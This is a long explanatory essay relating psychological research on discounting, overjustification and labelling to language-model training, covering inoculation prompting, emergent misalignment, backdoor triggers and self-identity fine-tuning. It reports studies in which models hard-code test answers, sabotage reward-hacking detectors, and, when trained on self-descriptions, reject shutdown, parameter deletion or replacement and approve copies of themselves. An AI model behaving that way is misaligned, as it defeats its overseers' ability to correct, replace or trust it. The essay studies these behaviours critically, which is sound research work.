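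The observer has learned almost nothing, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates of praise. That ratio was 4 to 1 without the payment and is about 1.06 to 1 with it.

A reason against the act has the opposite effect, which Kelley called augmentation. When praising the task would cost the man money, he might praise it 40 per cent of the time if he liked it and 4 per cent of the time if he did not. His praise would then raise the probability that he liked it from 50 per cent to 0.20 / 0.22, or 91 per cent.

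People discount less than they should by this calculation. In 1967, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro and estimate the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 to 70. When the students believed the writer had chosen a side, their average estimates were 59.6 for a favourable essay and 17.4 for a hostile one. When they believed the writer had no choice, the averages were 44.1 and 22.9. The gap between the averages only halved, although an assigned essay should have been very weak evidence of the writer's attitude.

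The formula also limits what discounting can explain. As long as people who like a task are at least as likely to praise it as people who don't, praise cannot lower the estimate. A payment can therefore stop an act from changing someone's attitude, which is all the $20 did in Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment, but it should not make people enjoy something less than they did before.

### Rewards for drawing

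Yet rewards sometimes appear to do that. The best-known example is a 1973 study by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett of nursery school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. The researchers promised one group a "Good Player" certificate for drawing some pictures. A second group drew pictures and received the same certificate as a surprise, and a third drew without receiving one. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out in the classroom, and observers behind a one-way mirror recorded how much of their free time the children spent using them.

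| Group | Children | Share of free time spent drawing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Promised a certificate | 18 | 8.6 |
| Surprised with a certificate | 18 | 18.1 |
| No certificate | 15 | 16.7 |

Children who had drawn for a promised certificate later drew about half as much as the others. Lepper and colleagues called this overjustification. The children already had a good reason to draw, and the promise gave them a second one, so they could conclude that they were drawing for the certificate. A surprise certificate had no such effect, presumably because a child could not have been drawing to get it.

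Discounting is only part of this explanation, because on its own it should have left the children's interest unchanged. They would have needed further evidence to conclude that drawing was less fun than they had thought. The offer of a prize might have been that evidence, since adults usually promise prizes for doing chores or taking medicine, not for play.

The effect may also have had nothing to do with inference. *Retrospective Discounting and Augmenting in an Overjustification Procedure* (Carstens, 1983), a doctoral dissertation, contrasts the discounting account with the possibility that promised rewards change how people perform the task, for example by distracting them. A child who rushes through a drawing to get a certificate may enjoy it less at the time. Judges in the 1973 experiment rated the promised group's pictures the worst of the three groups, which fits this account, but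 a child who had come to see drawing as work might also draw carelessly.

### The dispute over when rewards reduce interest

More than a hundred experiments followed, and psychologists disagreed sharply about what the results meant. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined about 100 of the experiments in 1994. They defended that analysis in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Cameron and Pierce, 1996), where they maintained that rewards do harm only when they are tangible, expected and given regardless of performance. Even then, people spent slightly less free time on the activity but said they liked it as much as before. Praise increased both measures.

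In 1999, Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan analyzed 128 experiments and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The table gives the average effects they found, in standard deviations, on how much people chose to do the activity once the rewards had stopped.

| Reward | Effect on free choice (d) |
|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 |
| For performing well | −0.28 |
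| Praise or other positive feedback | +0.33 |

Part of the disagreement was about which experiments to average together. A reward can hardly reduce interest in a task nobody finds interesting, so including dull tasks can hide a loss of interest in enjoyable ones. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, analysed dull and interesting tasks separately. Rewards increased later engagement with dull tasks. They reduced later engagement with interesting tasks when the rewards were tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to performance, but not when they were given for reaching a standard. In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), Deci, Ryan and Koestner had already responded to an earlier account of this work, saying that it appeared to repeat the errors of the Cameron group's previous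 analyses.

The two sides therefore agree about the case closest to Lepper's experiment, in which people expect a prize simply for doing something they enjoy, and they agree that praise usually helps. They still disagree about rewards for good performance. A prize for winning a game, for example, is both an outside reason to play and evidence of being good at it. The findings may not extend far beyond the laboratory. According to *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, a review of research from psychology and economics, nearly all the experiments measured persistence at simple tasks such as puzzles and drawing, often with children.

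The human evidence is mixed. Rewards can weaken the link between what people do and what they later choose to do, but in the 2024 replication, telling students they were free to refuse did not affect how much their attitudes changed.

### How inoculation prompting works

Two research groups independently developed the same technique in October 2025, and both called their papers *Inoculation Prompting*. One group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), used a coding example that shows each step.

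Suppose a developer has a set of programming problems with flawed solutions. One problem asks for a function that finds the smallest prime divisor of a number, and includes a test that the function returns 2 when given 10. The solution in the data returns 2 for every input, so it passes the test without solving the problem. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score.

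If the developer fine-tunes a model on many such examples, the model learns to cheat. When it is asked for a function that extracts the first element of each list in a collection, it returns the exact answer to the test it was shown.

To inoculate the model, the developer keeps the flawed solutions but adds an instruction to each prompt, such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". The developer fine-tunes the model on these pairs, then removes the instruction before deploying the model. Given the problem about lists, the inoculated model writes a function that works for any input.

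Both versions of the training data contain the same solutions, but the reason for them differs. In the ordinary version, the model cheats in response to an honest request, while in the inoculated version it follows an instruction to cheat.

### Tests on four unwanted behaviours

Wichers and colleagues tried the technique on four datasets that each taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. They compared it with ordinary fine-tuning, both alone and with a safety instruction added when the model was used, such as a request for a general solution. They also tried training instructions unrelated to the bad habit.

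| Bad habit in the data | Model | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-coding answers to tests | Qwen 2 7B | More correct solutions and less cheating; with two of four prompts, more correct solutions than before any training |
| Rating a restaurant review higher if it mentions ambiance | Llama 3 8B | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that the habit had cost |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer in mathematics | Gemma 2B | Less agreement with most prompts that called the user correct, usually with a small loss of skill |
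| Harassing people in an online debate | Qwen 2 7B | Less harassment than with a safety instruction for four of five prompts, and slightly more persuasive replies |

The result for Qwen 2 is striking because every solution in its training data was a cheat. The model probably still learned from these solutions how to follow instructions and write valid Python. Instructions unrelated to cheating, such as a ban on the programming language C#, worked much worse, so a mere difference between the prompts used in training and those used afterwards does not explain the benefit.

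The technique also depended on the exact wording of the prompt. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" greatly reduced Gemma's tendency to agree with users, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Prompts that asked the model to praise the user only reduced its praise, and it still endorsed users' wrong answers. This fits the idea that a reason applies only to the behavior it explains, just as paying someone to be polite explains their politeness but not their opinions.

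Wichers and colleagues report several drawbacks. Two of the six models became more likely to show the bad habit when a prompt asked for it, and one of these, Qwen 2.5, also followed harmful instructions more often. Longer training sometimes weakened the protection. Adding the prompts to clean data, which contained no bad habit, did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, but it made the model trained on online debates worse at following instructions in general. A developer also has to know what the unwanted behaviour is before training starts.

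### Stopping a narrow habit from spreading

In the other *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested whether the technique could control which of several habits a model learns from the same data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to arithmetic problems written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model then used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When the training prompts said "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals. When the prompts asked for capitals instead, it kept the Spanish and dropped the capitals.

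Tan and colleagues' more important experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad conduct makes a model behave badly in general. For example, a model trained to write insecure code may express hostility to humans in conversations unrelated to code. They used three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art and music, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. They trained three copies of each model and sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts nearly eliminated the misaligned answers for all three datasets. The models still learned the narrow habit and showed it without the prompt.

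The prompt's content mattered here too. A detailed description of a model that writes subtly faulty code worked about as well as the general prompt, but a placebo prompt with almost the same wording and no mention of faults did not work.

Tan and colleagues also trained a model on 6,000 samples of insecure code, each with a special sequence of characters in the user's message, and 6,000 secure samples without it. The model then misbehaved only when it encountered the sequence. Telling the model in a training prompt that it was evil whenever the user's message contained "an unusual token" largely stopped the sequence from triggering misbehavior, even though the prompt did not identify the sequence. Telling the model only that it was evil worked much less well, presumably because this also applied to the secure samples and so did not account for how the insecure ones differed.

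### Reward hacking in realistic training

Both papers used fixed sets of example answers. A month later, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks vulnerable to such cheating, taken from Anthropic's own training.

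A model trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues learned to cheat, and around the same time it became misaligned in ways that the training had not rewarded. When asked to improve software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of trials. The researchers then changed one line in the training prompts to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99 per cent of cases, but its broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

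This experiment is closer to self-training than the others because the model was trained on behavior it had generated itself. It also better matches an outside reason in the human sense, because a statement that cheating is acceptable changes the circumstances of the act, whereas "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is an instruction to be a certain kind of agent.

### Why a request might reduce what a model learns

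Researchers have offered three explanations for these results, and they make partly different predictions.

Tan and colleagues favour the idea that the prompt makes the training answer less surprising, which leaves less for the model to learn. Training adjusts the weights in proportion to the model's error. In a simple choice between cheating and not cheating, a cheating example pushes the model towards cheating with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model already gives to cheating. The push is 0.95 if the model would cheat 5 per cent of the time on an ordinary prompt, but 0.20 if it would cheat 80 per cent of the time when asked to.

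Alternatively, the model may learn to cheat only when given the instruction. It would then behave well without the instruction, just as someone who drives on the left in Britain drives on the right in France.

According to the third explanation, the prompt changes what the training data imply about the assistant's character. An assistant that cheats when asked for honest work is presumably dishonest and may well be dishonest elsewhere, whereas one that writes a deliberately useless function because the user wanted it is merely obedient. Tan and colleagues suggest that inoculation prevents emergent misalignment because the prompt explains away the malign intent that the model "perceives" in the data.

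Wichers and colleagues sketch a formula that helps to separate the first two explanations:

change without the prompt = *k* × (rate in the training data − starting rate with the prompt)

The part in brackets is what remains to be learned when the prompt is present, and *k* is the share of that learning that carries over when the prompt is absent. For example, a model might cheat on 5 per cent of ordinary prompts before being trained on data that consist entirely of cheating. Without inoculation, nothing changes between training and use, so *k* is 1, and perfect training raises the rate to 100 per cent. If training instead includes a prompt that makes the untrained model cheat 80 per cent of the time, and half the learning carries over, the rate on ordinary prompts rises by 0.5 × (100 − 80), or 10 points, to 15 per cent. With a weaker prompt that produces cheating only 20 per cent of the time,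 and the same *k*, the rise would be 40 points, to 45 per cent.

A small *k* can protect the model even if the prompt has no initial effect on it. If the untrained model cheats 5 per cent of the time with or without the prompt, but only a fifth of the learning carries over, its cheating rate rises by 19 percentage points instead of 95. These numbers are invented, and Wichers and colleagues present the formula as a rough guide.

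### Evidence for each explanation

If surprise matters, prompts that bring out more of a behaviour before training should protect better against it. Wichers and colleagues found correlations in this direction of 0.57 for cheating by the model Mixtral, 0.57 for agreeing with users, 0.69 for harassment and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. But three prompts made Gemma agree with users very often and protected it poorly. The prompts also protected Qwen 2 against cheating, although none of them had produced any cheating before training.

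Wichers and colleagues suggest in a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that Qwen 2 was bad at following instructions at that stage. That would explain why the prompts failed to produce cheating, but not why they worked. The prompts cannot have worked by making cheating less surprising at the outset, so the model may have learned during training to connect cheating with the instruction.

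Tan and colleagues ran a cleaner test of surprise by creating a new association. They trained a Qwen 2.5 model to answer in Spanish when the prompt said "You are Bob" and in capitals when it said "You are Alice", then fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. "You are Bob" now protected the model against learning Spanish about as well as an explicit request for Spanish did, though it had no such effect without the earlier training. "You are Alice" protected less well against capitals. The Bob prompt makes Spanish more expected without giving an excuse for it. But the result also fits the explanation based on character, since the model could treat the answers as evidence about Bob rather than about itself.

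*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński et al., 2026) provides strong evidence that models tie the behaviour to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that leads it to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. On one measure, the inoculated model showed the unwanted behaviour nearly 100 per cent of the time in the right context, compared with 31 per cent for a model trained without inoculation. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every training run unless the test prompt was very close to it. Dubiński and colleagues present both results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

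A much wider range of prompts than the original instruction can often revive a behaviour. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that these include prompts with similar keywords or structure, and even direct negations, such as a statement that the model is not a malicious, evil assistant. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word to mark the contexts where bad conduct was appropriate. The model often still showed misaligned behaviour when the prompt containing the word was negated, so it responded more to the word than to the sentence's meaning.

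The parallel with human discounting is weakest here. Someone who praised a task for money would not praise it again after hearing that there was no money this time. But a model that misbehaves after reading that it is not evil has at least learned to associate certain words with misbehavior.

Even so, some results are hard to explain unless the meaning of the conduct matters. The prompt about malice protected models trained on odd musical tastes, which are neither malicious nor likely to follow from a request for malice. After inoculation, models still wrote insecure code but were no longer generally hostile. In an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, training on insecure code caused little general misalignment when the user had asked for the code for a computer security class. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread of misalignment without reducing the cheating that had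 caused it. In each case, the prompt seems to have changed what the conduct implied about the model's character. However, the model could still have learned to be generally misaligned only when given the training prompt, and tests without that prompt would not reveal this.

The evidence best supports a combination of the three explanations. A prompt reduces how much the model has to learn, confines some of what it does learn to similar prompts, and affects how far a narrow habit spreads. Researchers could isolate the last effect by comparing prompts that make a model cheat equally often but give different reasons, such as "You enjoy cheating" and "This user needs an example of cheating for a class". If surprise were all that mattered, the two prompts would protect equally well.

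The resemblance to attribution theory, the branch of psychology that includes discounting, is an inference. Neither Tan and colleagues nor Wichers and colleagues cite that research. However, both Tan and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues describe a prompt as "explaining away" behavior. Statisticians use that phrase for the same logic, in which evidence for one cause of an event lowers the probability of another.

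### Attempts to remove the hidden triggers

Several projects try to keep the benefit of inoculation without leaving a trigger behind. The method in *Inoculation Adapters* replaces the prompt with a small set of extra weights, which the developer removes before deploying the model. Ordinary prompts then cannot easily reproduce the training conditions, and the method left substantially fewer unexpected triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a selective version of inoculation that narrows the triggers and preserves more of the traits a developer wants.

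*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a repair that is itself a form of self-training. The researchers first have the inoculated model answer questions without the inoculation prompt, because it behaves well in that condition. They then train the model to give those same answers with the prompt restored.

### Self-training without a stated reason

In a typical self-training loop, the prompt gives the model no outside reason for the behaviour it learns. Suppose a model trains on its own preference for the candid answer about the sister's novel. The user asked for advice but did not ask for candour, so the model has no outside reason to be candid. Later users will ask similar questions in similar words, so *k* in the formula is close to 1. If inoculation works as these experiments suggest, the model should learn candour as a general habit rather than as a response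 to a particular instruction. This is an inference, because none of the experiments compared self-judging models with and without a stated reason.

The same reasoning suggests that a single round of training should have a limited effect, because a model gives its own answers a higher probability than answers from elsewhere. If it already recommends candour 60 per cent of the time, an example of candour has a training effect of 0.40 (1 minus 0.60), compared with 0.95 for an example of conduct it would show only 5 per cent of the time.

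Developers can also remove an outside reason that was present when the model wrote its answers. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Alexander Turner (2025) tested this in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*. They had a model solve problems under a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution in which it cheated, and trained it on the rest without the prompt. Even so, it cheated more often afterwards. The remaining solutions apparently still carried traces of the encouragement, and the model learned these as its normal way of working. *SIGMA* deliberately relied on the same carry-over.

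A developer could reverse the procedure to keep a trait from becoming a default. Wichers and colleagues outline a version for reinforcement learning. The model answers an ordinary prompt, and the developer adds a request for the unwanted behaviour only before the update. Azarbal and colleagues found that a method of this kind can reduce reward hacking. In a self-training loop, the added line might say that the user had asked for blunt advice. But the developer would have to know that the model's judgments favoured bluntness, and a self-judging model can develop preferences that nobody has thought to look for.

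## How self-descriptions change conduct

An act reveals less about a person when there is an outside reason for it, whereas a label such as "tidy" or "voter" presents conduct as part of who the person is. Psychologists have tested whether such labels change what people do, and researchers have recently run similar tests on language models, either by stating an identity in the prompt or by training a model to describe itself in a certain way. These experiments start from the description and look for a change in conduct, whereas Wu and colleagues trained models on reactions and looked for the beliefs behind them.

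### Telling children that they are tidy

*Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior* (Miller, Brickman and Bolen, 1975) compared two ways of getting fifth-grade pupils to stop littering. One class repeatedly heard that they were neat and tidy people. A second class repeatedly heard that they should be neat and tidy, and a third received no treatment.

Cass (2014), in a summary on a student blog, reports that the treatment lasted eight days. Before it began, 15 per cent of the class that would be called tidy threw a written assignment in the bin, compared with 16 per cent of the class that would hear the lessons and 20 per cent of the untreated class. The label was therefore false when the teacher began to use it, but the class given the label improved the most. Two weeks later it had kept its improvement, while the class that had heard the lessons had fallen slightly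 below the untreated one.

Miller and colleagues suggest that persuasion often fails because it implies something unflattering. A child who hears that he should be tidy can conclude that he isn't. Labelling him tidy avoids this and also hides the attempt to persuade. They also found that second-grade pupils did better in mathematics after repeatedly hearing that they had the ability or the motivation to do well than after hearing that they ought to.

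Praise may explain part of both results. A group that simply received rewards for solving problems also did well in mathematics, and the teacher in the littering study praised the "tidy" class for not dropping sweet wrappers. The littering study also had only one class per treatment, so if the pupils in one class happened to follow a few tidy classmates, the result would look the same as an effect of the label.

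### The "be a voter" experiments

Christopher Bryan and colleagues (2011) tried a much subtler label. Before an election, they gave people a ten-question survey that referred either to "being a voter" or to "voting". They expected the noun to make voting seem like a way to claim a valued identity. Turnout was higher in the group that read the noun, by 13.7 percentage points among 88 people in California and by 10.9 points among 214 people in New Jersey.

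These effects are very large for such a small change in wording. In the Californian study, only 18.2 per cent of the people who answered the "voting" survey failed to vote. Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016) calculate in *Reply to Bryan et al* that the noun "voter" would therefore have had to bring 75 per cent of the likely non-voters to the polls to raise turnout by the reported 13.7 percentage points.

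The same researchers had already tried to repeat the finding with far more people. In *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016), callers gave the two surveys to 4,468 registered voters before the 2014 primary elections in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee. Turnout was one percentage point lower among people who heard the noun (95 per cent confidence interval −3.8 to +1.8), but they gave more favourable answers on seven of the ten questions. The label seems to have changed what people said about voting but not whether they voted, though the two groups were answering slightly different questions.

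Bryan and two of his original co-authors replied that the noun should work only when people value the identity it names. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and fewer than a tenth were competitive enough to attract much public attention. Gerber and colleagues answered that the 2011 article had not mentioned this condition. They also found a difference of only 0.2 points in districts where the closest primary was decided by less than 5 per cent.

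Gerber's team tried again in more prominent elections in 2015 and still reported no effect. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien (2019) reanalysed the data in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* and disputed that result. They argued that the statistical model contained too many overlapping control variables, and that some people had taken the survey on election day after voting. Across 270 other ways of analysing the data, the median effect was a rise of 3.6 points. The journal later attached a correction to this article.

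The best test so far, *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* (Gerber, Huber and Fang, 2020), avoids most of these disputes. The researchers fixed their analysis in advance and ran the survey online the day before the 2016 presidential election.

| Election | People compared | Turnout after "being a voter" (%) | Turnout after "voting" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, California, 2008 | 88 | 95.5 | 81.8 |
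| Governor, New Jersey, 2009 | 214 | 89.9 | 79.0 |
| Primaries, three states, 2014 | 4,468 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| President, seven states, 2016 | 1,678 | 75.9 | 78.5 |

The 2016 difference of −2.6 points has a standard error of 2.0, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −6.5 to +1.3. This excludes both the original effects and the 3.6 points from the reanalysis. A single noun in a survey probably has little or no effect on turnout. The failure of the voting experiments leaves the human evidence for labelling thin, but it does not refute the "tidy" result, because that class heard its label for days, with praise, from a teacher who could see how the pupils behaved.

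### Training models to say what "I" refers to

Researchers can go further than labelling a language model and train it to describe itself in a particular way. In *The consciousness cluster*, James Chua and colleagues (2026) trained models to claim that they were conscious. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, report that this was enough to give various models a set of related preferences about shutdown, weight deletion, memory, monitoring and autonomy.

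A model that learns to claim consciousness may also learn such preferences, because in human writing, beings with experiences nearly always have interests, including an interest in staying alive. Hao and Ho tried to find a more neutral starting point by leaving out consciousness and varying only what the model used "I" to refer to.

They used five identities:

| Identity | What "I" refers to | When "I" ends |
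|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact set of trained parameters | When no copy of those parameters exists |
| Instance | One running process and its current context | When that process ends, even if another replays its context |
| Family | The whole series of related models | When the series has no members left |
| Goal | The outcome that the model works towards | When no system pursues that outcome |
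| Preference | The model's stable dispositions | When nothing has those dispositions |

Hao and Ho wrote 100 questions about these matters, such as what counts as the same individual, and had Claude Opus 5 paraphrase each one 11 times. Another Claude model, Opus 4.6, answered all 1,200 questions under each identity. Opus 5 then checked every question and answer to make sure none stated or implied a preference, desire, intention, action or value judgment, or claimed consciousness. An answer under the weights identity could state that the model ends when its parameters no longer exist, but not that this would be bad.

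The researchers fine-tuned five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on each set of answers, producing 25 trained versions. The models were gpt-oss-120b, Muse-Glimmer-30B, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B.

The filter may have missed the reasoning that each model wrote to go with the training answers, because Hao and Ho describe checking only the questions and answers. If a model treated its own end as a loss in that reasoning, the training would have reinforced that too.

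### Which changes the models rejected

In the modification scenarios, a model that checks records has to approve or decline a change to itself. One proposal would replace its parameters and delete every copy of the old ones. Others would end its running process, retire its model series, or replace its objective or its preferences. Either choice would meet the team's requirements, and the operator leaves the decision to the model. Hao and Ho presented each proposal to each version 64 times.

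They report that every version became more likely than the untrained models to reject the change that would end its own "I". The rises were 45 percentage points for weights, 52 for instance, 27 for family, 8 for goal and 24 for preference. Their results for individual models do not fit this description. The untrained models already rejected a change of preferences 97 per cent of the time, so a rise of 24 points is impossible. The reported figures are much closer to the gap between each version and the versions trained on the other four identities. Averaging the individual results over the five models allows both comparisons:

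| Change proposed | Rejected by untrained models (%) | By the version whose "I" it would end (%) | By the other four versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the parameters (weights) | 53 | 71 | 24 |
| End the process (instance) | 29 | 62 | 7 |
| Retire the series (family) | 39 | 82 | 58 |
| Replace the objective (goal) | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| Replace the preferences (preference) | 97 | 91 | 67 |

After training, resistance rose clearly for three of the five identities, by 18, 32 and 43 points. It did not rise for the other two, though for preference it had almost no room to rise. Each version also protected what it called "I" more than the other versions protected that same thing. This comparison has some merit because all the versions had the same kind of training and differed only in the description. But much of the gap arose because training made the other versions more willing to accept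 changes, not because it made the relevant version more protective. The untrained averages are also unreliable, because gpt-oss refused to answer most of these questions before training. It reached a decision about its parameters in only 9 of 64 attempts.

In the retention scenario, the model chose three of six features to carry over to a second deployment. The weights version included the exact parameters 98 per cent of the time, against 28 per cent for the untrained models. The instance version included the conversation history and memories 82 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent. The preference version stayed at 59 per cent. The family version's choices depended heavily on wording. It included an archive of earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model) only 5 per cent of the time, but when Hao and Ho reworded the option as "the current model series", it did so 90 per cent of the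 time, against 20 per cent for the untrained models.

### Copies and successors

A further scenario suggests that the weights version had learned to apply the rule about when "I" ends, and not just to favour options that mention parameters, as a model trained on thousands of words about them might. Hao and Ho proposed to shut the model down, delete its parameters and hand its work either to an identical deployment or to an unrelated model. Both proposals mention the deletion, but under the weights description only the second ends the model. The weights version approved the first in 74 per cent of cases and the second in 18 per cent.

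| Version | Approved replacement by an identical copy (%) | By an unrelated model (%) | Trained successor as its continuation (%) | Gave successor more data on its own identity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 47 | 58 | 4 | – |
| Weights | 74 | 18 | 11 | 77 |
| Family | 74 | 28 | 48 | 88 |
| Goal | 95 | 52 | 44 | 77 |
| Preference | 84 | 13 | 43 | 67 |
| Instance | 11 | 5 | 10 | 69 |

The identities that allow several copies of the same "I" also made models more likely to approve an extra copy of themselves that had no practical use. Average approval rose from 15 per cent to between 42 and 53 per cent, but Gemma's fell from 69 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent. Hao and Ho regard the self-replication result as their most consequential finding, but it held in four of the five models.

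The last two columns of the table come from scenarios in which the model configures its successor. In one, it could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, as a separate individual that puts the model's instructions first, or as a separate individual that follows the operator. The untrained models chose the last option 96 per cent of the time. The family, goal and preference versions chose it in 41 to 46 per cent of cases and mostly chose continuation otherwise. Hao and Ho describe this as going against the operator's instruction, but the operator gives no instruction about which option to choose and leaves the choice to the model. For the family version, "continuation" also accurately describes a new model in the same series.

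The other successor scenario is the closest to self-training, because the model chooses training data. The successor's data contained six equal groups of examples, each expressing a different identity, and the model could raise one group's share from a sixth to a half. The trained versions chose the group that matched their own identity in 67 to 88 per cent of cases.

Hao and Ho conclude that the models acted to continue themselves and not merely to spread a belief. Their evidence is a third choice, in which the family, goal and preference versions almost always let the successor keep the feature they identified with. A model that was only spreading its belief could have given the successor a different feature and trained it to identify with that one, but these versions did so only 2 to 3 per cent of the time. Three of Hao and Ho's own results weaken this conclusion. First, the untrained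 models made much the same choices. Second, the trained versions of the three models that Hao and Ho checked chose almost as before when the successor belonged to an unrelated deployment, where a drive to continue oneself should not apply. Third, the instance version also promoted its own identity, although no successor can be the same running process. A simpler account is that the models had learned a view of what a model is and passed it on as correct.

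In all of these tests, the models only picked an option in reply to a single message. None had tools, faced an obstacle or had to keep up a course of action, so we don't know whether a version that chooses to decline an update would act to prevent one. Hao and Ho also trained each version only once, so they cannot tell how much the results would vary between training runs. And the models did not come up with the descriptions themselves. In self-training, a model might rarely write about itself, or might describe itself as a set of weights in one answer and a character in another. Such descriptions could have a much weaker effect than 1,200 answers that all agree.

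### A preference that follows the name

A self-description can also affect a model without any training. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models. In most of them, the model received a list of good words, such as "peace", and bad words, such as "war", and wrote one of two names after each. A model that always paired its own name with the good words and its rival's with the bad ones would score 100 per cent, and a model with no preference would score 50 per cent.

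On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all favoured themselves, with scores from 87 to 98 per cent. When the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, the preference vanished, with scores of 51 and 53 per cent. The website's hidden instructions apparently identify the model as ChatGPT, and the programming interface leaves this out. Without that information, GPT-4o did not reliably identify itself, and when asked which version of Claude it was, it answered Claude 2.0.

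This accident let Lehr and colleagues assign a model an identity with one line of text. They told each model either its true name or the name of the rival in the word test. The table gives the share of words that each model paired in favour of its real name.

| Model | Rival | Told its real name (%) | Told it was the rival (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Gemini | 94.3 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o | Claude | 91.2 | 0.4 |
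| Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT | 98.9 | 55.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude | 89.5 | 11.8 |

In three of the four cases, the false name reversed the preference completely. The effect also appeared with Kingo, an invented model that the models could not have learned about in training. Saying "You are not ChatGPT" often strengthened the preference for the other model, so mentioning a name was not enough to produce the effect.

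Lehr and colleagues also argue that the models were not merely playing a role, since an instruction to be neutral and unbiased hardly reduced the effect. This evidence is weaker, because a model could follow both instructions by playing a ChatGPT that believes it is being fair. Models given no name still paired words such as "me" with good words, which is stronger evidence. "Me" already has favourable associations, perhaps because people usually write well of themselves, and a name may take on those associations.

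The preference also appeared in practical judgments, though it was smaller. When GPT-4o was told that it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered hospital chatbot 0.15 points safer on a seven-point scale than a Gemini-powered one. When told that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT-powered chatbot 0.55 points less safe. Across similar tests with job candidates and security software, the models significantly favoured the option linked to their assigned identity in 20 of 24 comparisons. Other opinions sometimes outweighed the assigned identity. For example, Gemini rated a Claude-powered medical chatbot as safer than a Gemini-powered one even when told that it was Gemini.

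### When a model judges its own answers

When a model judges its own answers, the effect of this bias depends on what it compares them with. Suppose a judge scores answers out of 5 and adds 0.3 to any it takes to be its own. In the loop that Yuan and colleagues built, one model wrote all the candidate answers, so each would gain 0.3, and their order and the training pairs would stay the same.

The 0.3-point bonus a model gives answers it recognizes as its own matters when some of the answers it scores come from other sources. If the model's candid advice about the sister's novel deserves 3.6 and a person's tactful advice deserves 3.8, the bonus raises the model's answer to 3.9 and it wins. Preference optimization would then make the model more candid only because it had recognized its own work. The bonus also matters when a developer keeps every answer above a fixed score. If the threshold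 is 4, an answer by the model that deserves 3.8 would score 4.1 and be kept.

If this kind of bias comes from the label, a developer could remove it by hiding who wrote each answer. Earlier research suggests other causes. Lehr and colleagues recount that models favour their own judgments, and those of related models, even after researchers control for quality. One explanation is that models prefer familiar text. In that case, hiding the author would not help, and the bonus would no longer cancel out among a model's own answers, because the most typical answer would gain the most. Training would then strengthen whatever the model already tended to write.

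Lehr and colleagues changed the model's name, not the authorship of answers it had to grade, so their experiments cannot separate these causes. A direct test would have a model score the same pair of answers several times, with the labels correct, swapped and absent. If the scores followed the labels, what the model counts as "I" would also matter. A judge that had learned to see its whole model family as itself, like one of Hao and Ho's versions, might then favour answers written by its predecessors or successors too.

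## How arguing and thinking strengthen people's attitudes

In self-persuasion, people come up with their own reasons for a view, which a label such as "tidy" doesn't give them. Someone who has to defend a position looks for arguments in its favour and may end up believing them. Similarly, people who describe a person or event in a way that suits a listener tend to remember it later as they described it. People's existing opinions can also become more extreme when they merely think about or repeat them, though the evidence for this is weaker.

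### Speakers and listeners

Irving Janis and Bert King published the classic experiment on self-persuasion in 1954. Students took turns giving an informal talk from a prepared outline while others listened. The talks were about the future of cinemas, the supply of meat and the prospects of a cure for the common cold. On cinemas and meat, the speakers' opinions moved further towards the talk's position than the listeners' did. There was no such difference on the cold cure, and Janis and King noticed that speakers on this topic had kept closer to the outline.

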